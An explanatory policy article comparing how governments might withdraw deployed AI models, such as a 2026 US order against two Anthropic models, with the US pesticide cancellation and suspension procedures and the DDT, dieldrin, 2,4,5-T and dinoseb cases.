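# Procedures and evidentiary standards for withdrawing a deployed AI model

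## What withdrawing a deployed AI model means, and why pesticide law is the comparison

Withdrawing a deployed AI model means taking it out of use when people outside the company that made it already rely on it. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers late that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

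Governments have taken cars, drugs and chemicals off sale for decades, under statutes that specify who decides, on what evidence and after what kind of hearing. Such rules are new or missing for AI models. US pesticide law offers a long record for comparison. Since 1972 it has contained a full procedure for ending the sale of a previously lawful product, and manufacturers, farmers and environmental groups have fought over that procedure ever since.

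### Models, weights and the people who build on them

An AI model of the kind now in general use is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and software uses them to turn a user's request into an answer. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

The weights of a hosted model stay on computers controlled by the developer (the company that makes the model and puts it on the market) or a cloud partner. Fable 5.2, the current successor to the model in the June order, reaches customers through Anthropic's own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These four companies, acting together, can therefore end all access to it.

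The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file itself. People download it, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. They can also remove its safeguards, and CFG, a European think tank, points to thousands of versions on the model-sharing website Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An order against a hosted frontier model may therefore keep its abilities scarce for some months, but probably not for years.

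European law calls the developer a "provider". It uses "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into its own AI system, and "deployer" for an organisation or professional that uses such a system at work. The wider term "downstream dependent" covers any business, public body or person whose product or work relies on someone else's model. Suppose a software company builds a contract-checking tool on a hosted model, a city's legal department buys the tool, and a builder waits for the department to approve a contract. A shutdown would affect all three, but only the software company has an agreement with the developer.

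### What "withdrawal" can cover

People use "withdrawal" for several acts that differ in how much they stop and for whom. The mildest is a restriction, which removes the model for some users, uses or places but not others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of how organisations have responded to real AI incidents, counts a paused rollout, a halt in one country and a limit on particular functions as restrictions, and lists withdrawal from commercial markets separately. One of its cases is a change OpenAI made to how ChatGPT answers questions about personal difficulties, after criticism of its handling of users in distress.

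A restriction can only be as narrow as the developer's systems allow. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A regulator that wants to issue narrow orders has to know beforehand which distinctions a developer can enforce.

In pesticide law, a suspension temporarily stops a product for everyone while somebody decides whether it may come back. AI developers use the word for action against a particular customer or workspace. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls companies use once a model is running, lists this kind of suspension alongside slowing down requests, retiring a version and shutting down the whole platform.

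The EU's AI Act also distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to stop the further supply of an AI system that is still in the supply chain. It defines a recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it.

These definitions fit models awkwardly because they cover AI *systems*, the finished products into which a firm builds a model. Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall "the model", but the Act does not define those words separately for models. Withdrawal and recall are almost the same for a hosted model. Customers never hold a copy, so a developer that stops answering requests has done both. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking the file off its website,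 but has no way to recall copies already downloaded.

Developers also retire models for their own reasons, often because a newer model has replaced them. OpenAI announces retirements by email and on a public page and allows a transition period, according to *Beyond Training*. Some developers also promise to remove models on safety grounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company's commitment to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" for not specifying what would trigger removal. Such a promise is hard to enforce because the company that made it also decides when it applies.

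Some effects of a deployed AI model persist however a government or developer withdraws it. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that workflows that depend on the model and biased decisions remain after a shutdown, and that organisations therefore need a protocol for tracing and repairing them.

### The pesticide statute in outline

Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) in 1947 and added the core of its present withdrawal procedure in 1972. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the act. With certain exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. Registration amounts to a licence, and its holder is called the registrant. According to EPA's *Summary of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, an applicant must show, among other things, that the product, used as specified, "will not generally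 cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment."

The Act defines "unreasonable" by weighing the risk to people and the environment against the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. A fairly dangerous product can therefore stay on sale if growers gain a great deal from it and have nothing better, while a less dangerous one may have to be withdrawn if it has good substitutes. Residues in food must meet a stricter standard, "reasonable certainty of no harm", under which the growers' gains mostly don't count.

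Cancellation permanently ends a pesticide's registration, after notice and, if the registrant wants one, a hearing. If EPA finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend the product while the cancellation case runs, and in an emergency the suspension can take effect before any hearing. In 1988, Congress ordered the re-registration of pesticides first registered before November 1984. Their makers had to supply missing studies so that EPA could judge old products by current standards. This took until 2008, according to EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review*.

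### Why the comparison is a good one

Pesticides resemble AI models in ways that make withdrawal hard. Both are already in use when doubts arise. Ending a pesticide's licence disrupts everyone who has planned a season's work around it, whereas refusing a first licence disappoints only the applicant. Much of the risk also falls on people who never chose the product. Pesticide spray can drift onto a neighbour's land, and an AI model can help an attacker break into a hospital's network.

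In both fields the maker holds most of the evidence. Under the *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (as compiled by EPA, 2008), an applicant for registration must describe its tests and their results if the agency asks, or cite data already available. After registration it must report any further facts it has about unreasonable adverse effects. An AI developer has the weights, its own test results and the records of use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, government bodies and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Outsiders can still make important findings, and the June order followed a report by researchers at Amazon.

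Makers also resist withdrawal. According to EPA, a pesticide registrant facing cancellation can demand a trial-like hearing before an administrative law judge, appeal within the agency and then go to court. Pesticide companies have used these routes since the 1970s. AI companies have so far objected but complied. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order while obeying it, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). With so much revenue at stake, they would surely use a right to a hearing if a statute gave them one.

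Withdrawal also affects users. Before it cancels a pesticide, EPA must consider the effect on farm production, farm prices and retail food prices, under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*. A registrant that wants to drop its own product must wait through 30 days of public comment, and the agency normally holds the request for 180 days if a minor crop would lose a pesticide it needs. For AI models, the only equivalent is each company's notice policy. After the June order, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advised businesses to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider spreading work across several, though he acknowledged that this could be costly and inefficient.

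It is less certain how much people depended on Fable 5 in June. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, so that figure is more plausibly the number of people who could use it than the number who had built anything on it. The company's older models also stayed available throughout.

### Where models and pesticides differ

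Most AI models have no licence to cancel. In pesticide law, cancellation takes away a permission, and at the hearing the burden of proof lies on those who want to keep it. Companies in the United States do not need permission to release a model. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, expressly declines to authorise mandatory government clearance before release and does not specify who may order a halt, as *The Law of Stop* points out. The EU does not require a licence either. Providers of the largest models must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting a threshold for computing power used in training, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, but they need not wait for approval.

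A government without a licensing law has to use a power written for another purpose, and is bound by that power's terms. The Commerce Department used export controls, which depend on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American with bad intentions would have kept access while the company's own foreign engineers lost theirs.

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the models were offline that night. To cancel a pesticide, EPA ordinarily must send the Department of Agriculture a draft notice 60 days before issuing it, and the notice takes effect at the earliest 30 days after that. It is not obvious whether the faster process for AI models justifies a higher or lower evidentiary standard. An agency that can stop a product the same evening has less reason to act early on thin evidence.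 But the ease of reversal also makes a mistaken order seem less harmful than it is, since restoring service does not undo a deadline that a customer missed during a three-week outage.

Model weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. FIFRA lets EPA permit the sale and use of existing stocks of a cancelled pesticide, and requires manufacturers, sellers and commercial applicators to report how much they hold and where. This works because the stock is physical and runs out, whereas weights can be copied almost for free and no register of holders exists. For open-weight models, the most important decision may therefore have to come before release, when there is the least experience of harm to draw on.

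Developers replace models within months. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. EPA acknowledges that a full Special Review, its older procedure for examining a suspect pesticide, can take many years. An agency working at that pace would rule on a model long after its developer had stopped selling it.

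Rapid replacement also makes it unclear what a withdrawal order should cover. A pesticide registration covers a product with a stated formula and label. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and when Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. A statute would have to specify whether an order applies to the weights alone, to the weights and their safeguards, or to successor models as well.

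Any government that wants to withdraw models lawfully must answer these questions. Who must prove that a model is too dangerous, or safe enough, and to what standard? What evidence can justify an order when the developer holds most of it? What restrictions may an agency impose before the proof is complete, and for how long? Who can demand a hearing, and how soon must a court review the order? How can the procedure finish while the product is still on the market? What does a government or a developer owe to people who built on the model in good faith?

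## How a pesticide registration is cancelled, step by step

EPA begins by announcing that it intends to cancel a pesticide's registration. If nobody with a stake in the product objects within 30 days, the registration ends. An objection leads to a hearing, and the registrant can keep selling the product until EPA issues a final order, unless EPA separately suspends the registration. The main steps are in Section 6(b) of FIFRA, and the hearing rules are in 40 CFR Part 164.

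### Before the notice

The head of EPA, the Administrator, first need only find that the pesticide "appears" to break the act, or to generally cause unreasonable adverse effects when people use it in line with "widespread and commonly recognized practice" (*7 USC 136d*). A registrant therefore probably cannot defend a product by pointing to label directions that most farmers ignore. By this stage EPA has normally weighed the risks and benefits and taken public comment, although the act does not require this. EPA turns to cancellation when registrants cannot or will not change the terms of use enough to deal with the risk.

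EPA then sends the draft notice to the Department of Agriculture and the Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists who advise EPA on pesticides, 60 days before issuing it. The Department's copy includes an analysis of how cancellation would affect the farm economy. The Secretary of Agriculture has 30 days to comment, and EPA must publish any comments with its reply. If the Secretary does not comment, EPA may issue the notice as soon as the 30 days end. The panel comments on health and the environment, and any meeting it holds is public.

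Neither the Secretary nor the panel can veto the notice, but the Secretary can agree to a shorter timetable and the panel can agree to waive its review. Otherwise, the Administrator can bypass them only by finding that a suspension is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard to human health.

### Thirty days to object

The notice of intent to cancel must give EPA's reasons and their factual basis. EPA sends it to the registrant and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Cancellation takes effect 30 days after the later of those two events unless the registrant corrects the fault, if possible, or a person "adversely affected" asks for a hearing. An uncontested cancellation can take effect about two months after the Secretary of Agriculture receives the draft notice, or three months if the Secretary comments.

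EPA cannot extend the 30 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Practice Governing Hearings* (1973), the request must reach the agency's hearing clerk in time, and a postmark by the deadline is not enough. It must come with written objections that state the facts the objector relies on and the product's registered uses. A company that forgets to list one of its products cannot add it after the deadline.

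The Administrator can also skip the proposal to cancel and call a hearing on whether the registration should end. Anyone who wants to take part then has at least 30 days to respond.

Farmers and other users may ask for a hearing, but according to EPA it goes ahead only if a registrant agrees to it or somebody else wants to become the registrant. If every registrant gives up, the cancellation takes effect even if users object. That makes some sense for pesticides, since a licence is of little use if nobody wants to hold it. The same rule in a statute for AI models would prevent a business that depends on a model from contesting an order that the developer had accepted.

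### The hearing

An administrative law judge, an agency official who hears cases, runs the hearing. Part 164 forbids the judge and the Administrator from discussing the merits privately with any party, including the EPA staff arguing for cancellation.

Anyone may apply to intervene in the hearing, and the judge should readily agree as long as this does not unreasonably broaden the issues. An intervenor has the same standing as the original parties and can call and cross-examine witnesses. People who do not intervene can at most submit a brief.

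Before the hearing, the parties exchange lists of documents and witnesses, with a summary of what each witness will say. A party can demand further material from another only if the judge finds that it has significant value as evidence, is not available elsewhere, and can be obtained without unreasonable delay. The judge can issue subpoenas and hear trade secrets in closed session. If a party asks and the judge thinks it worthwhile, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences answers disputed questions of scientific fact in a public report, due within 60 days.

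The side seeking cancellation presents its evidence first, but the side defending the registration has to convince the judge that it should stand. The judge can admit relevant evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, and then decides how much weight to give it. Witnesses usually testify in writing and then face cross-examination.

Neither the statute nor Part 164 limits how long the evidence may take. The deadlines below start to run only when it has ended.

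| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest day after the last evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed findings and briefs | All parties | 20 days | 20 |
| Replies, after which the hearing closes | All parties | 10 days | 30 |
| Initial decision | Administrative law judge | 25 days from the close | 55 |
| Appeal | Any party | 20 days from the initial decision | 75 |
| Response to the appeal | Other parties | 7 days | 82 |
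| Final order | Environmental Appeals Board | 90 days from the close | 120 |

The judge can add 30 days to the briefing, the parties can agree to extend the final 90 days, and the pesticide stays on sale throughout.

The Environmental Appeals Board, a body within EPA, decides cases for the Administrator and can refer a case to the Administrator personally. It may accept or reject any part of the judge's decision. If nobody appeals and the Board does not take up the case itself, the judge's decision becomes final. The final order must rest on substantial evidence in the hearing record and include detailed findings of fact. EPA must also publish its analysis of the effect on farming. EPA's own staff cannot challenge the final order in court, but other parties have 60 days to do so.

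Congress did set a firm deadline for cancelling conditional registrations, which let a company sell a pesticide while it supplies missing data. If the company fails to supply the data and contests the cancellation, EPA must hold the hearing and reach a decision within 75 days of the company's request for a hearing. This is feasible because the hearing covers little more than whether the company met its conditions, which is much quicker to judge than whether a product is dangerous. Similarly, a developer's failure to hand over test results could in itself be a ground for withdrawing an AI model.

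### DDT, from the first notices to the ban

DDT was a cheap, long-lasting insecticide that American farmers began using widely after 1945. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959, and by the early 1970s more than 80 percent of the remaining use was on cotton. Public concern had grown since 1962, when Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew attention to the effects of pesticides on wildlife. The DDT case began under the older version of FIFRA, and Part 164 dates from 1973, so some details differ from the present rules, but the sequence of notice, objection, hearing and order was the same.

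EPA issued the DDT cancellation notices only because a court ordered it to. The Environmental Defense Fund had asked for cancellation in October 1969. The Secretary of Agriculture, who regulated pesticides until EPA took over in December 1970, found "substantial questions" about DDT's safety, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971). On 7 January 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington ordered EPA to issue the notices, and EPA did so for all remaining DDT products on 15 January.

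The Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, declined to suspend DDT in the meantime because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard. The court made him reconsider, but he came to the same conclusion (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), so sales continued.

Thirty-one companies that made and sold DDT products demanded a hearing. It ran from August 1971 to March 1972 and included testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The transcript was 9,312 pages long, and the parties submitted more than 300 documents. EPA's staff and EDF argued for cancellation, while the Department of Agriculture, which held DDT registrations of its own, argued against it. A company that only used DDT also took part. Ruckelshaus later wrote that users could appeal a cancellation even if no registrant did, a wider right than the one EPA describes today.

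The old act also let registrants request a scientific advisory committee, and Montrose, the last manufacturer of the basic chemical, did so. In September 1971 the committee confirmed DDT's hazards and recommended suspending it or rapidly cutting its use, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

The hearing examiner, as administrative law judges were then called, was Edmund Sweeney. In findings that EPA issued on 25 April 1972, he recommended withdrawing the notices for everything except non-military mothproofing and a fruit spray made from a close chemical relative of DDT. According to *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), a blog post that compares his report with the Administrator's order, Sweeney accepted that DDT harmed wildlife but judged that its value as a pesticide outweighed that harm. He found the evidence that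 it caused cancer in humans inconclusive.

EPA's staff and EDF appealed within the agency. Ruckelshaus would normally have left the appeal to a subordinate, but he decided it himself and overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972. EPA's *DDT* (1975) reprints his opinion. He considered DDT uncontrollable once farmers had applied it, because it lasted for years, spread through soil erosion and evaporation, and built up in the food chain. The companies blamed the damage on past overuse and careless spraying. Ruckelshaus replied that they had no persuasive evidence that the current volume, even with careful spraying, would cause no further damage.

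He relied heavily on evidence from birds. In the laboratory, birds fed DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, laid eggs with abnormally thin shells. Eggs collected in the wild after DDT came into wide use also had thinner shells than older eggs in museums. He treated tumours in mice as a warning that DDT might cause cancer in people. The companies cited studies of exposed workers and volunteers, but he found none of the studies adequate to detect a disease that takes so long to appear.

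He judged the benefits to be smaller than Sweeney had because farmers had substitutes. Methyl parathion and related insecticides broke down faster than DDT and could protect cotton at similar or lower cost. He therefore counted as a benefit only what DDT could do that the substitutes could not. He also saw little reason to defer to Sweeney, who had presented several disputed facts as conclusions of law and had not based his findings on which witnesses he believed. The D.C. Circuit, which upheld the order in December 1973, noted that Sweeney was a specialist in coal-mine accidents.

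Ruckelshaus spared public health and quarantine uses, and rewrote the label so that only federal officials and state health departments could order them. Exports continued because the act did not cover them. He let growers and registrants ask to present more evidence for three small crop uses, on onions, green peppers and sweet potatoes in storage, and a request would put the cancellation of that use on hold. They would then have to show that a shortage would otherwise follow and that their use would not put undue stress on the environment. EPA still cancelled the last crop registrations on 16 April 1973 and refused a new one for stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973).

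The DDT ban took effect on 31 December 1972, six and a half months after the order. Ruckelshaus delayed it because the substitute, methyl parathion, was better for the environment but much more dangerous to the person spraying it. The hearing record linked four deaths to its introduction on tobacco farms. EPA and the Department of Agriculture used the delay to train farmers in its use. An order against an AI model could create a similar hazard if it pushed users towards an open-weight substitute with weaker safeguards.

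EPA could still make exceptions. It allowed DDT against a weevil in Washington and Idaho in 1973 and 1974, and against a forest moth in the Northwest in 1974. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 450,000 acres of cotton, because the state had no substantial new evidence that might change the 1972 order. Part 164 now applies that test to anyone who wants to bring back a cancelled use.

### Ending some uses and keeping others

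A registration covers particular uses, each pairing a pest with a place, such as boll weevils on cotton. EPA can cancel some uses and leave the rest. DDT had lost most of its uses this way before 1971. Between November 1967 and April 1969, according to EPA, the Department of Agriculture ended DDT's use against house flies and roaches, in milk rooms, and on the foliage of more than 17 crops. In August 1970 the department cancelled its use on 50 food crops, on several kinds of livestock and in buildings. Often nobody appealed, and by the time of the hearing the companies were defending only 16 uses. Most of the evidence about benefits concerned cotton.

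A change of classification is milder still. FIFRA classifies pesticides for general or restricted use, and as a rule only certified applicators and people under their supervision may apply restricted-use products. If EPA proposes to reclassify a product as restricted-use, the registrant has the same 30 days and right to a hearing as in a cancellation. The final order can also require new labelling or packaging. EPA must consider such restrictions before it cancels a registration, and must explain the ones it chooses.

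Each use may look harmless when judged alone. When someone tries to revive a cancelled use, Part 164 addresses this by requiring the Administrator to consider the cumulative effect of all past, present and expected uses.

Cancelling individual uses would suit AI models in principle, because a model that gives dangerous help with one task may be harmless and valuable for most others. It would be harder to enforce than it is for pesticides. A pesticide label lists the allowed crops, and an inspector can see what is growing in the field. The developer of a hosted model has to infer the use from the wording of a request, and people who want forbidden help can disguise their purpose.

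### What the procedure did well, and what it cost

Ruckelshaus had not sat through the hearing, but the full transcript let him decide the case and explain where he disagreed with the hearing examiner. The record was also useful later, when the House Appropriations Committee asked for a review of the DDT ban. EPA checked his findings one by one against newer research, including nearly 500 articles on fish and wildlife, and reported in 1975 that the new data contradicted none of his findings on wildlife. EPA was reviewing its own decision, but it set out each finding beside the newer evidence so outsiders could check the result.

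Cross-examination exposed inconsistencies in one scientist's testimony on eggshells, and the companies used them to attack the whole theory. Ruckelshaus had to answer that attack in writing, and did so by showing that the laboratory results and the observations in the wild supported the same conclusion.

But the record contained only what the parties chose to submit. After seven months of hearings, Ruckelshaus could not find out how much DDT growers used on stored sweet potatoes, or how much of the onion crop depended on it. Sweeney had also excluded a report by a National Academy of Sciences committee that recommended phasing out DDT, as well as testimony about fishermen who could not sell contaminated fish. Ruckelshaus thought both exclusions were wrong.

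The main drawback was delay. The order came 17 months after the notices, and the ban took effect more than three years after EDF first asked for it. Americans used about 13 million pounds of DDT in 1971, when the notices were already out, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Under some conditions, DDT stays in the soil for many years.

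## How a pesticide is suspended before the case is decided

DDT stayed on sale for almost two years after EPA issued the cancellation notices, because the agency chose not to suspend it. Section 6(c) of FIFRA gives EPA two ways to stop a pesticide while the cancellation case runs. In an ordinary suspension, the registrant gets a warning and a quick hearing, and sales continue until EPA rules. In an emergency suspension, the ban starts immediately and any hearing comes afterward. EPA used the emergency power against the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986 and did not use it again until August 2024.

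### Imminent hazard and the expedited hearing

EPA can suspend a product only if it finds that suspension is necessary to prevent an "imminent hazard" while the cancellation case is decided. FIFRA defines this as a situation in which continued use during that time would likely have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, which includes people, or would put an endangered species at unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" has the same meaning as in the rest of the act, so EPA must weigh benefits as well as risks, but only for the duration of the case. When EPA suspended the weedkiller DCPA in 2024, it assumed the case would take at least 18 months (*Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products*, 2024).

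The courts have read "imminent" broadly. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*, Judge Leventhal (1975) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the term covers more than a crisis. EPA needs a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that the cancellation process realistically takes. Exposure during that time can count even if the illness appears decades later, so EPA could use the power against suspected carcinogens. Because a suspension is a preliminary judgement, Leventhal also accepted that EPA may act with the support of respectable scientific authority even if scientists still disagree.

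A suspension can therefore rest on less settled evidence than a cancellation, but the harm has to be more pressing. EPA reads the cases as requiring harm that is more likely, more immediate and more severe.

EPA must send the registrant its findings on the hazard and issue a notice of intent to cancel before or with the suspension order. The registrant then has five days to request an expedited hearing and file its objections. If it doesn't request a hearing in that time, the order can take effect and, under the U.S. Code, no court may review it. If it does, the hearing must start within five days unless both sides agree to wait.

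The only issue at the hearing is whether an imminent hazard exists. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings* let EPA appoint a presiding officer who is not an administrative law judge and who can only recommend a decision. Others whom the suspension would harm may apply to join, but they must show that they would substantially help settle that issue.

Once the evidence ends, the presiding officer has ten days to send recommended findings to the Administrator (in practice the Environmental Appeals Board), who has seven days to issue the final order. During the same period, the parties have four days to propose findings and until the twelfth day to object to the officer's recommendations. In a cancellation case, the final order may come up to 90 days after the hearing closes. Neither procedure limits how long the parties may take to present evidence.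 EPA assumes the whole suspension process takes about four months.

### Acting before the hearing

Four months can cover a whole spraying season, so EPA may suspend a product before telling the registrant if it finds an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing. The ordinary warning opens a period in which people can lawfully keep selling and spraying the product, so it would allow the exposure that EPA wants to stop.

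FIFRA does not define "emergency". In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, the first court ruling on an emergency suspension, Judge Harvey of the federal trial court in Michigan defined it as a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take (Harvey, 1979). He compared the scheme to an ordinary lawsuit, in which a court can issue a restraining order for a few days, then an injunction until trial, then a permanent one. At each of the first two stages, the judge asks what would happen during the wait for the next. Harvey told EPA to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what the public would gain from continued use in the meantime, and how much information the agency had.

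The registrant can still demand an expedited hearing on the same timetable, but the ban stays in force during the hearing. Only EPA and the registrant take part. Others harmed by the order, such as growers, may file briefs, and anyone who files one counts as a party if the case later goes to court. Limiting participation keeps the hearing short but excludes the people who know most about what the product is worth to them.

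EPA may also issue an emergency order before it has prepared a notice of intent to cancel, but the order expires if EPA doesn't issue the notice within 90 days. Without this deadline, EPA could keep a product off the market indefinitely on a provisional finding and never open the case in which the registrant could regain the right to sell it.

| | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
| --- | --- | --- |
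| Harm that EPA must expect | Serious harm during a cancellation case, which may take 18 months or more | Serious harm during a suspension hearing, which may take four months |
| Notice of intent to cancel | Before the suspension order or with it | Within 90 days, or the order expires |
| Sales during the expedited hearing | Continue | Stop |
| Who takes part | EPA, the registrant and anyone the presiding officer admits | EPA and the registrant; others may file briefs |

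The 90-day limit applies to the notice, not to the decision. If EPA has issued the notice and no registrant pursues the expedited hearing, the ban lasts until the cancellation case ends, however long that takes.

### Aldrin and dieldrin: a suspension in two months

Aldrin and dieldrin were closely related insecticides used mainly on corn, and Shell Chemical was their only American manufacturer. The Environmental Defense Fund asked EPA to cancel and suspend them in December 1970. Ruckelshaus issued cancellation notices in March 1971 but refused to suspend. The D.C. Circuit sent the refusal back to him, and in December 1972 EPA refused again. The cancellation hearing opened in August 1973 and was still going a year later. By then, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1974), 225 million pounds of formulated product had followed the notices.

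On 2 August 1974 Russell Train, the next Administrator, gave notice that he intended to suspend both chemicals, citing evidence that had emerged since December 1972. The timing mattered because Shell planned to start its 1975 production run on 1 September, according to Time's *The Dieldrin Dilemma*.

The expedited hearing ran from 14 August to 12 September before Herbert Perlman, the administrative law judge already hearing the cancellation case, and dealt only with cancer. EPA relied on tests in which dieldrin caused tumours in five strains of mice, and on weaker evidence from rats. Some of the most damaging results came from Shell's own laboratory.

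Shell answered that mice develop tumours spontaneously and are a poor guide to people. It preferred a study of 69 workers at its Dutch plant, none of whom had developed cancer after more than ten years of exposure. EPA's witnesses replied that the group was far too small and that cancer might take 30 years to appear, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Shell Battles to Save Dieldrin and to Weaken Federal Controls* (1974). The workers also had only about eight times as much dieldrin in their blood as North Carolinians who had absorbed it from food and air.

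Shell then argued that its published mouse study had overstated the cancer rate by leaving out 60 healthy animals. Its scientist suggested under oath that some might have been caught in the food hopper. Its lawyer later attributed the omission to a counting error. Perlman said the story "does stretch the credibility a little bit."

Perlman was about as critical of Shell as the *Reporter*, which plainly sided against the company. He gave the worker study no weight and called Shell's forecasts of crop losses "amazing", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974). He recommended suspension on 20 September, and Train ordered it on 1 October, 60 days after his notice. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in April 1975 but told EPA to reconsider letting people sell and use stocks made before 2 August. EPA also moved against heptachlor and chlordane in 1975,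 according to its *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975).

The aldrin case shows that the fast hearing can handle difficult science, but Perlman had already heard a year of testimony on the same chemicals. An agency without that earlier testimony would find the deadlines much harder to meet.

### 2,4,5-T: an emergency order on one disputed study

EPA first used the emergency power on 28 February 1979, against certain uses of the herbicides 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Manufacturers could not make either without also producing TCDD, a contaminant that killed animal fetuses at tiny doses. In one of Dow's own studies, rats that received a billionth of a gram of TCDD per kilogram of body weight a day had more pups die at birth or soon after.

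The new evidence concerned human miscarriages. Nine women around Alsea, in the forests of western Oregon, had blamed theirs on spraying. EPA asked ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, to examine the women's answers to a questionnaire, and they found no demonstrated link. It then commissioned a larger study from Colorado State University. The researchers collected records from seven hospitals for 1972 to 1977 and divided the number of women treated for miscarriage by the number of live births. The ratio was higher in the sprayed forest region than in eastern Oregon or a nearby city. It peaked in June and followed the spraying with a lag of two or three months. The researchers warned that a correlation did not necessarily mean causation. Their report reached EPA only weeks before the March spraying season.

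Dow and 20 other plaintiffs sued within six days. They pointed out that the study counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and that doctors in the forest region might simply hospitalise more of their patients. They also attributed much of the pattern to one abnormal month, June 1976. Harvey thought some of these criticisms serious, but Dow had no data to show that hospital practice differed, and his task was to look for a clear error of judgement. On 12 April he left the ban in place "with great reluctance", adding that he would not have issued the orders himself on that evidence.

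EPA can therefore use its emergency power on the basis of a single contested human study if animal evidence points the same way. The case also shows that a court can do little about a decision it thinks is mistaken. EPA issued its cancellation notice on the same day as the emergency orders, so the 90-day limit had no effect. The main case moved slowly. Environmental Law Reporter (1980) describes a fight over subpoenas for TCDD studies that researchers refused to hand over because the studies were incomplete.

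### Dinoseb: the growers EPA never got round to

American farmers had used dinoseb for nearly forty years before EPA received two studies in June 1986 that raised its concern about the chemical. The agency feared birth defects in the children of exposed women, and sterility in men. On 7 October 1986 it issued an emergency order and a notice of intent to cancel nearly 300 registrations. Four registrants asked for a hearing, which opened on 20 October. They withdrew ten days later, for reasons not given in the record.

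That left growers in the Pacific Northwest, who used dinoseb on peas, snap beans, cucurbits (the squash and cucumber family) and caneberries such as raspberries. They had no right to start a hearing themselves, so they petitioned EPA to reconsider. EPA refused for peas and beans on 1 April 1987, and two days later, with the growing season at hand, the growers went to court. The trial judge found that the ban could cost them $39.2 million that year and allowed them to use dinoseb under twelve conditions.

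In January 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the emergency order was arbitrary. Judge Kozinski, writing for the court in *Love v. Thomas*, accepted that EPA had properly substantiated the dangers but found that it had not adequately assessed the economic harm of suspension, which it had to weigh against them. EPA had given its economists about two weeks to assess nearly a hundred crops. They started with the largest, such as soybeans, peanuts and potatoes. One of them testified that they "flat ran out of resources" by the time they reached peas and beans, each about 2 percent of national use. They never reached caneberries or cucurbits.

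The economists also consulted no outside sources, because EPA considered suspension proceedings too sensitive for that, and they never compared dinoseb's performance with that of its substitutes. EPA then applied national averages to the Northwest, where it had reason to know they would not fit. Black nightshade, a weed with a toxic berry about the size of a pea, grows in the region's pea fields. EPA acknowledged in its notice that most alternatives controlled the weed poorly, and processors would reject a contaminated crop. The region also grew 95 percent of the country's commercial raspberries, in competition with Canadian farmers who could still use dinoseb. EPA had not examined the effects on the processing plants and the towns that depended on them.

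Kozinski also doubted the emergency. EPA had justified its haste mainly by the autumn spraying of potatoes, but farmers had finished that spraying by the time it published the order. Northwestern growers would not need dinoseb until spring, so EPA could have suspended its use on some crops or in some regions first and spent the winter studying the rest, or held a hearing. He limited the ruling, saying that EPA need not study every region before it acts when human health is under immediate threat. In this case, though, EPA already had substantial warning of a regional disaster and did not follow it up.

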